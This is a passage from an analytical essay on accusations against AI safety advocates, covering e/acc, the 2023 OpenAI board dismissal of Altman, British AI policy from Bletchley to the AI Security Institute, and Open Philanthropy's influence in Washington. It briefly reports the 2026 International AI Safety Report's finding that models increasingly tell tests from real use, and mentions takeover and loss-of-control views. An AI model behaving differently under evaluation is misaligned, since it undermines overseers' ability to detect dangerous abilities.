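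According to Gizmodo, the movement's central belief is that an "ever-accelerating interplay between capitalism and technology" drives progress. Verdon and his friends based this on physics, arguing that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy, that living things and markets are both examples, and that a civilisation should therefore keep increasing its energy use and its intelligence. In their view, anyone trying to slow AI was working against this process. Even if the physics were right, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a tendency in nature isn't a reason to want what it leads to. People resist many such tendencies, including disease.

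Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably didn't care about thermodynamics. They liked building things, disliked regulators and thought effective altruists were gloomy. Andreessen added the label to his own profile, but unlike the movement's founders, he said that AI would never have aims of its own and would always serve people. The founders wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence, so in their view the process could still be going well if machines took over from us.

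Nick Land, the British philosopher from whom Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine", had gone further in the 1990s, writing that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Land, one of Andreessen's patron saints, expected something like what the doomers feared but did not think it worth preventing.

### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Its announcement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and did not mention safety. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran another technology company; and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been on the board of an effective altruist charity in Britain.

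Later evidence mostly supports the board's stated reason. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, said within days that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. After Altman returned, the company hired a law firm to examine the decision. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the decision came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, but it published only a summary and had good reason to want the matter closed. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2025 Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

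Safety was therefore part of the dispute only as one of the subjects on which some directors thought they couldn't trust what Altman told them. A board with no interest in effective altruism might also dismiss a chief executive if it couldn't trust what he said.

Over that weekend, before this evidence was available, accelerationists on X described the dismissal as a coup by "decels", their word for people who want to slow technology down. They said it showed that effective altruists, given power, would wreck the most successful AI company in the world for the sake of a theory. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in *The Information* that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the benefits of AI. The best evidence for this reading came from an open letter in which nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. They wrote that the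 directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

That remark alarmed shareholders. But a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity legally controlled OpenAI, and the company had told investors in writing that this purpose came before their profits. The directors were describing the arrangement that Altman had helped design.

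The episode also fits badly with Andreessen's model. In June Altman closely matched the description of a bootlegger, since he had signed the extinction statement and recommended licences to the Senate, but by November accelerationists were defending him from the Baptists. The directors who were supposed to demonstrate the power of effective altruism also lost. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. At most, the affair shows that a nonprofit board could not hold out against the company's staff and its largest investor.

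### The same target as the ethicists

Timnit Gebru and Torres place accelerationists in the same family of ideas as the doomers, which fits with Land and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appearing on one list. The manifesto is good evidence for their view. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff", thinks that Earth could hold 50 billion people and wants many more to settle other planets, all of which resembles Bostrom's thinking. E/acc's founders did try to distinguish themselves from transhumanists, whom they considered too attached to human beings.

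Andreessen also grouped his opponents together. In the June essay he says worry about hate speech and bias "branched off from" the AI risk movement and took over from it under the name "AI alignment". He has this backwards, because safety researchers brought "alignment" into general use. AI ethicists such as Gebru came from a separate line of research and mostly disliked the safety researchers. Gebru, whom Andreessen thus counted as a kind of doomer, considered him and the doomers branches of one ideology.

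Ethicists and accelerationists told some of the same stories, especially about Bankman-Fried, the rationalists and the money from effective altruists. Both also said that talk of extinction served large AI companies. But while the ethicists wanted disclosure and liability, Andreessen wanted companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever" and existing criminal law to deal with misuse. A legislator persuaded only by the shared story would have had no basis for choosing between these policies.

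### What the firm told officials

Andreessen Horowitz made a different case to governments, arguing for open source in two documents that do not seem to contain the cult charge. On 3 November 2023, less than three weeks after the manifesto, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz sent President Biden a letter about his new executive order on AI. LeCun and the games programmer John Carmack were among the other signatories. They argued that open-source software makes AI safer and more competitive, and that the order's reporting rules would burden small companies. In *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, the firm also praised open source, saying it gives academics "an unbounded laboratory" free of commercial licences.

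Both documents contain a false statement about the technology. The firm told the President and the Lords that although safety advocates often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". That July, Stuart Russell had told the Senate that developers can't explain how their models work inside, and researchers at every large laboratory would have agreed. Carmack later said he hadn't proofread the letter, and he and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, conceded that the claim was wrong. This error mattered more than any insult in the essay, because officials could ignore the word "cult" but would have had a real reason to worry less if they believed that engineers could now read a model's reasoning.

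The firm's other letters were just as polite. In its letter to the sponsor of California's SB 1047, a16z (2024) called his wish to protect Californians "a laudable goal". Lobbyists are often ruder in public than in their letters. The firm presumably thought that a comparison with the Manson Family would move officials less than arguments about costs, start-ups and competition.

Some writers combined the two approaches. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* calls SB 1047 and a proposed federal bill the "products of a radical E.A. faction", but most of the article is about what the bills would do. An advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy drafted the federal bill, which no member of Congress had agreed to sponsor. The bill would have let an official shut down all frontier AI development for six months on his own authority, and would have made it a crime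 to sell even one powerful chip without the right form. Those are strong objections no matter who wrote the bill.

### Whether the big companies wanted the rules

Unlike the cult charge, the claim about regulatory capture was used in public arguments over particular policies. In an interview reported in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Horowitz said that parts of Biden's order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open-source software. A Wall Street Journal op-ed republished on the firm's website complained that every AI company on a new government advisory board either was one of the world's largest companies or had received money from one, and that all of them had publicly called for stronger regulation.

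This argument had some merit. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Microsoft had also supported licences, and start-ups might well have struggled to afford them.

But Biden's order did not create a licence. Its main requirement for developers was to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any publicly known model had used. This requirement would affect the largest companies first. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani listed the kinds of provisions that might affect the release of open models. They found nearly all of them in the order, but still called it "Good news on paper".

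The companies also tended to oppose specific rules once they were drafted. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was touring the world asking for regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Some of these companies probably are bootleggers who want only the rules that hurt their competitors. But then a law that the big companies oppose is unlikely to be their scheme, and Andreessen's allies made the accusation against those laws too.

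Andreessen Horowitz later worked with Microsoft, one of the supposed bootleggers. The op-ed in the *Journal* had quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as an example of big companies calling for stronger safeguards. In November 2024 Smith and Microsoft's chief executive signed a joint policy statement with Andreessen and Horowitz, according to Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups*. The statement, a16z's *AI for Startups*, says governments should adopt regulation "only if its benefits outweigh its costs".

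### Signs of influence

No law, order or committee report in the seven cases calls AI safety a cult, but officials sometimes used such language outside official documents, particularly after David Sacks joined the Trump administration.

In February 2024 the House of Lords committee that had received the firm's evidence warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Andreessen had made the same claim, but it concerns who would profit from regulation and has nothing to do with mailing lists or cults. Many other people had raised the same worry, and nothing links the committee's wording to the firm.

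In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended against restricting AI models whose weights anyone can download, as Andreessen's firm had wanted. The department had studied these models at the request of Biden's order. It said there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the models instead. Meta, many academics and the head of the Federal Trade Commission had also defended open models, so the department had plenty of support for that conclusion without Andreessen's essay.

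The firm had other means of influence. That same month, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump for president and promised him money, and the Republican platform pledged to repeal Biden's AI order. In December 2025, a week after Trump signed his order against state AI laws, the firm offered Congress its own ideas for a federal law, as The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reported.

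## Britain, 2023 to 2025: the safety summit, the Lords inquiry and the institute's change of name

Rishi Sunak's government took up the extinction warning early. On 29 March 2023 it published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation approach" to AI and left existing regulators to oversee the technology. Ten weeks later Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, and by the end of the year Britain had a public institute for testing the most advanced models.

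### From innovation to safety in ten weeks

On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The government's account lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, which all three executives had signed. Sunak said he understood that comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war would worry people, and that the government was looking at it very carefully. When he announced the summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

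A timeline in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) shows that the government funded its AI taskforce before the extinction statement was published. Ministers promised an expert taskforce on the day of the white paper, and on 24 April 2023 they gave it £100 million to build up British capability in large models. They appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it in June, and in September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its work on risk. In November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute and moved its other work, such as getting public services to use AI, back into the department. The extinction statement therefore came too late to explain why the taskforce was created, but it may help explain why its purpose changed.

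Hogarth had argued in April, in his article on "God-like AI", that companies should slow down. Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups who chaired the government's research funding agency, helped prepare the summit. The Taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Meanwhile, ministers disbanded two older advisory groups with broader remits, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the Lords that the government needed more agile advice and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

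### What Politico Europe reported

On 14 September 2023 Politico Europe published an article by Laurie Clarke headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". Clarke reported that effective altruists' worries about extinction had reached the centre of British policy through companies, advisers and research groups linked to the movement. Critics told her that this drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The article combined an origin claim with a funding claim, because Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the research in question.

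The links were real, since two of the four outside partners the Taskforce had named a week earlier, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, had received money from Open Philanthropy. ARC Evals was a model-testing group that grew out of Christiano's research centre. The other two partners were a cybersecurity company and a group that studies how the public can help govern technology.

But the choice of partners in September can't show why Sunak changed course in May and June. By then he had heard the warning from three chief executives, and Geoffrey Hinton had been in the news for weeks. Hogarth published his opinion before his appointment, so it didn't come from a grant or a government job. Critics had a better case when they asked why the government had chosen so few people who disagreed with him.

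Officials mostly answered the complaint about balance. Hogarth told the Lords there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and that the government should deal with it before turning to the opportunities. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the work was still balanced even though the rhetoric had changed. Camrose admitted that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk. These answers don't refute Clarke's account of the network, but a minister could accept national security as a reason for the Taskforce's priorities without having heard of effective altruism.

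Hogarth and his firm had invested in AI companies, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in businesses that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned him in public and the department's top official in private. It asked for more openness about such arrangements but found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the change in policy.

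### The summit at Bletchley Park

Sunak made his fullest case for the summit in a speech on 26 October. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he read out the extinction statement, which he attributed to hundreds of leading experts. He also said that some experts thought this would never happen, that people did not need to lose sleep over it, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. He used the scientists' authority to justify research and diplomacy, but rejected the kind of licensing that Bengio and Stuart Russell had asked the US Senate for in July.

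The government held the summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, partly because of its place in the history of computing. Turing and I. J. Good had worked there, but the summit's declaration mentions neither of them. In it, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They mentioned problems of control and of keeping systems in line with human intentions, but not extinction, and they did not commit to any particular law. Several leading companies also agreed voluntarily to let governments test new models before release.

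Kamala Harris, the American vice president, argued for a broader idea of danger in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an older man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. AI ethics scholars had made the same objection to the pause letter, and Harris made it without disputing where the fear of AI catastrophe came from.

### The report that Bengio chairs

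At the end of the summit Sunak announced that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report's remit was to assess evidence, not to recommend policies.

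The report is the most substantial result, in any government, of advocates' reliance on scientific standing. Ministers wanted a chair whom other countries would respect, and Bengio had earned that respect through his work in deep learning. But he then had to do more than lend his name. A reader of the report, unlike a reader of the extinction statement, can look up the studies behind a claim and see where the contributors disagree. Supporting evidence and disagreement among experts are two of the things Douglas Walton says a listener should ask about when given any expert's opinion.

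The official report was less alarming than the statement. Although it began with an appeal to authority, its 2025 edition told governments that experts disagreed about a future loss of control, which some considered implausible and others likely. It also said there was broad agreement that the AI of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. Critics could still object to a chair who had signed both open letters, but to show that this had distorted the report, they would have to identify evidence the writers had misjudged or omitted.

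Bengio and his colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. They reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities harder to detect before release. They saw early signs of behaviour that might lead to a loss of control, but judged that systems were not yet capable of causing one. Experts still disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. Bengio confirmed to *Time* that the United States had declined to back the report, unlike the year before.

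### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords committee examined the warning more carefully than anyone else in Parliament. It took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and published its findings on 2 February 2024. It reached different conclusions about catastrophic risk and existential risk.

| | Catastrophic risk | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | More than 1,000 deaths in Britain, or damage in the tens of billions of pounds | A global threat to human life |
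| Within three years | Unlikely, but possible | Almost certainly not |
| Within ten years | No estimate | "Highly likely" not |
| What the committee wanted | Warning indicators, and mandatory tests for high-risk models | Monitoring that does not distract from nearer problems |

In its summary, the committee called concern about existential risk "exaggerated". It was more hesitant in the chapter on risk, where it wrote that the danger had a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" and hoped that concern would decline as understanding grew.

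The committee's phrases resemble those of British intelligence analysts, who attach numbers to them. On the analysts' scale, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent, and a "remote chance" means 5 per cent at most. If the committee was using that scale, it left a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an existential disaster within ten years, and it would be odd to call a risk that large exaggerated. It presumably meant a chance of 5 per cent at most. It didn't explain how it reached its estimate for the next decade.

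According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Lords committee asked Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, where language models fell on a scale from limited to existential risk. Blunsom saw no strong existential risk from them. Russell told the committee that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He thought they lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to give them that ability.

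### Origin and funding claims in the evidence

The committee heard a good deal about who stood to gain from the warning. Andreessen Horowitz repeated its argument about regulatory capture. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that large AI companies would distract policymakers "with far-off, improbable risks". The committee also cited a Bloomberg story published during the Bletchley summit, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called such accusations from Meta preposterous.

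These are profit claims, and the committee relied on them. It concluded that ministers needed protection against regulatory capture and against groupthink, where one outlook dominates because nobody systematically challenges it. It recommended that officials bring in outside critics and measure how new rules would affect competition. But when it discussed existential risk, it considered what the models could do and how long the missing abilities might take to develop, and did not use anyone's motives to judge the size of the danger.

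Effective altruism appears only in footnotes in the chapters on capture, policy and risk. The committee cited Clarke's article twice, once for the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from problems such as bias and once for public interest in Hogarth. Timing may partly explain this, because the article came out nine days after the deadline for written evidence, which was 5 September 2023 according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. Some critics who met the deadline attacked the technology instead. McQuillan (2023) argued in *Response to call for evidence* that language models have foundational flaws and that the bubble around them would probably burst.

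Other footnotes suggest that the committee didn't consider the subculture's ideas tainted. It cited the Effective Altruism Forum on destructive cyber tools, and the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, on sudden leaps in capability. It also cited "Stochastic Parrots" on the harms that AI might do to society.

The committee cited authorities just as sparingly. It mentioned "concern for some in the expert community" and referred to Hinton only in a footnote, citing a Reuters story whose headline calls him an "AI pioneer" without naming him. Russell had more effect by arguing to the committee that developers were trying to make AI systems safe when they should be trying to make safe AI systems. The committee then recommended that the AI Safety Institute encourage designs that are safe from the start, "rather than focusing on retrospective guardrails".

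When the Lords debated the report in November 2024, Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, did appeal to authority, citing Hinton and the committee's own finding that the risk was above zero (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*).

### From safety to security

Labour won the general election in July 2024. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

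The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also presented the change as a way to raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its use, and announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start.

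Ministers ruled out work on bias, the ethicists' concern, and kept the work on extreme risks, which they would presumably have cut if critics of the extinction warning had won. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the partnership with defence scientists that came with the new name, arguing that advanced models have security weaknesses of their own. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle cited Bengio's report in a written statement to Parliament, saying that risks might come not only from people misusing models but "from the models themselves" (Hansard, 2025). In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million programme of research on keeping AI systems under control.

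Many observers thought the new name was meant to please Washington. Three days before Kyle's speech, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and both Britain and the United States had declined to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle did not give Washington's position as a reason, but it is a more likely influence than Clarke's article, which was by then 17 months old.

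Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech of July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate. No frontier AI bill has followed, and the government's update on its AI work, published on 7 September 2026, lists none.

### Signs of influence in Britain

Appeals to authority are easy to find in official statements. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech, and Kyle cited Bengio's report in a formal statement to Parliament. The claim that the warning came from effective altruists reached only the Lords committee's footnotes, and no minister gave it as a reason for a decision.

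Safety advocates also got some of what they wanted. Britain held a summit, set up an institute and backed a continuing scientific report, but it did not introduce the licences or compulsory tests that many of them thought essential. The critics got less of what they wanted. Labour's ministers did talk more about opportunity, as the Lords committee had urged, but they kept the institute and its research on extreme risks.

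Sunak had other reasons to act. He wanted Britain to lead in a new technology, company executives had urged him to take the risks seriously, and his officials worried about weapons and cyber-attacks. Those reasons might have been enough for a summit and perhaps an institute, but they explain less well why he asked an academic from Montreal to chair a report for 30 governments. The scientists' standing probably did make a difference to that choice. The new government wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington, which is enough to explain the change of name.

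## Washington, 2023 and 2024: Open Philanthropy's fellows and the federal AI Safety Institute

A month after Politico Europe reported on Rishi Sunak's advisers, Politico ran a similar but far more detailed article about Washington. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon named the offices and the sums, whereas Marc Andreessen had made a similar accusation in June without giving amounts.

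### Fellows and grants

Open Philanthropy paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that it "effectively created in 2022", according to Bordelon. Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the Senate Commerce and House Science committees.

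Bordelon also listed grants to groups that advise Washington on AI:

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy's grants |
|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019, and $42 million in 2021 |
| Horizon's first fellows | Nearly $3 million in 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
| RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s | $5.5 million for AI in April 2023, and $10 million for biosecurity in May |

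Jason Matheny led two of these organisations. He founded CSET, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and then became chief executive of RAND. In September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how RAND would spend much of the money it gave. It records that he divided one gift of $10.5 million among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for studies that policymakers could use. The grants continued after the publicity. Good Ventures, another foundation belonging to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists $2.5 million for RAND in April 2024, in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, and $6 million that August, in *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024). A funder that lets the recipient decide how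 to spend a grant probably isn't dictating the findings, but it does choose the recipient, and Matheny was already prominent among effective altruists.

### Who stood to gain

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. He regarded Open Philanthropy as part of the AI industry and said, "That is a conflict of interest."

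The ties he had in mind were real. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the network would push Congress into a licensing scheme that only the largest companies could satisfy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress would probably pay attention to AI only once, so time spent on extinction would leave less for the people existing systems were harming.

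Venkatasubramanian also asked what the extinction claims were based on and how likely they were to come true. Those questions are about the warning itself, and listing grants doesn't answer them.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work that bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. He argued that rules for frontier models would impose costs on the richest companies and so help smaller ones. Moskovitz said any profit from his Anthropic shares would go to his philanthropy. By 2025 the stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million, and he transferred it to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The transfer makes personal greed an unlikely motive, though his charity still has more to give away if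 Anthropic does well.

Levine and Raji could both be right, since a rule for only the largest models does not affect ordinary start-ups but may still discourage a newcomer from challenging the leading companies. Not everyone at those companies wanted licences. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said in June that he opposed them because the idea "looks like picking winners".

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme had no policy goals, did not select applicants for their belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. But Bordelon found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". In the same document, Open Philanthropy promised "ideological diversity" and said applicants needed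 no particular worldview. Both statements may have been sincere. A programme started by a funder known for worrying about catastrophe will attract people who share that worry, even if nobody tests their beliefs.

Zwetsloot did not tell Bordelon how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. Some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

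Bordelon had less evidence that the fellows had changed any policy. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow had worked on the licensing plan, and said only that the senator made his own decisions. Young's fellow worked mostly on biotechnology. Supporters and critics agreed that Congress accepted such fellows largely because it had few staff who understood the technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary.

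On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to people at the Omidyar Network, a group of organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, explained that the draft was unfinished.

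Alstott sent his email almost a month before Altman testified in favour of licensing. Blumenthal may therefore have heard the idea from someone other than a chief executive, but nobody has shown that his office was among the forty.

### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required safety-test reports from large developers and gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks. It also placed reporting duties on cloud providers, as *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) explains. Other parts dealt with privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers, which were closer to the AI ethics camp's concerns.

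In mid-December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to write the order. Schreckinger (2023), in the Politico newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, described this as RAND's "fingerprints" on the order. According to *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, Best of AI's summary of his article, Bordelon relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. He identified the reporting requirements for powerful models as RAND's main contribution and noted that they matched Open Philanthropy's priorities. He called Matheny and Alstott, who had worked together in the White House, "well-known effective altruists", a phrase quoted in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*.

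RAND did not deny its involvement. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), Hiday replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share that research with policymakers. He had said in October that strict guidelines kept any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. At an internal meeting that month, Matheny had told staff that RAND's work had "informed" an executive action due the following week.

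At an all-hands meeting in October, one RAND employee worried that the connection with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for objectivity, according to CryptoRank's *RAND's Role in Shaping Biden's AI Policy*. Bordelon's unnamed researcher went further, saying that RAND had become an "influence operation" by proposing the main provisions instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated the researcher's words.

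That distinction is hard for outsiders to apply. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later wrote to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel on 19 September 2023. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he treats this as proof of RAND's "outsized role". But by September the White House had been working on the order for months with RAND's help, so Alstott may have been recommending measures he already knew officials favoured.

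The order also omits the licences Alstott had proposed in April. A president probably could not have created a licensing system without Congress, so the omission doesn't show that officials disagreed with him.

The episode supports a limited claim about funding. People whom Open Philanthropy funded wrote drafts of a presidential order, and the public learned of this only afterwards. Officials could still have judged the drafts on their merits.

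### The House committee's letter

The order assigned much of its safety work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Two days after Biden signed it, the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The next day, NIST staff told the House Science Committee they planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition. They did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a congressional briefing on 11 December.

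Six members of the committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director on 14 December. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, names the signatories, who included the chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. They asked NIST to award money openly and to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other scientists.

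The members wrote that findings in the AI safety community are "often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from revising work after experts have criticised it. They added that its researchers disagree about basic definitions, and that organisations in the field often hide behind secrecy and fail to support their claims. The members listed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement among the claims made without evidence. They also cited Raji and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute.

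Most of these complaints are about method. A committee can check whether researchers publish their data and whether outside experts review it, regardless of the researchers' social ties. The word "self-referential" comes closest to an argument from origins, because it suggests that members of one community keep confirming each other's beliefs. Alvin Goldman's test for independent experts makes this a serious objection. But a critic has to show that it applies to each paper, since machine-learning researchers of every opinion publish work before peer review and cite their friends.

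The letter does not mention effective altruism. Politico made that connection later that month in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. An AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, both anonymous, said that RAND was one of the intended recipients and that members and staff were worried about its ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk. A spokeswoman for Lucas would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, and Lofgren's office declined to comment.

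The sources may have been right that the members objected to RAND's ideology. The members did cite a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. But the only evidence of an ideological objection comes from two anonymous sources, one of whom worked for a company that might have had to follow NIST's standards. In the official text, the members objected to weak science and to grants awarded without competition.

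In January 2024, RAND published an experiment that answered the complaint about evidence better than its spokesmen had. Teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. This finding applied only to the models of 2023, but a think tank producing alarming results for an alarmed donor would probably not have published it.

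### What became of the grant

A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about the partnership. NIST does not appear to have announced any such grant to RAND, and neither organisation seems to have publicly explained what happened to the plan.

Later in 2024 NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a centre to test and evaluate AI. The university says the money came through NIST's existing programme of research grants in measurement science. The House members had asked for this kind of ordinary procedure, but nothing shows that NIST had once intended this money for RAND.

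The House members had not tried to stop the institute. In February 2024 Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, who had both signed the letter, asked for an additional $10 million to establish it, and Lofgren joined them (Rep. Haley Stevens's office, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Maria Cantwell, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had made the same request a month earlier (Nextgov, *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, 2024).

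Knowing where Horizon fellows worked would not have helped anyone predict what these lawmakers would do. The first three senators had Horizon fellows, and Cantwell's committee had hired one. But the House Science Committee also had one in October 2023, two months before its leaders wrote the harshest official criticism of AI safety research that year.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 7 March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST were threatening to resign because the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was about to appoint Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

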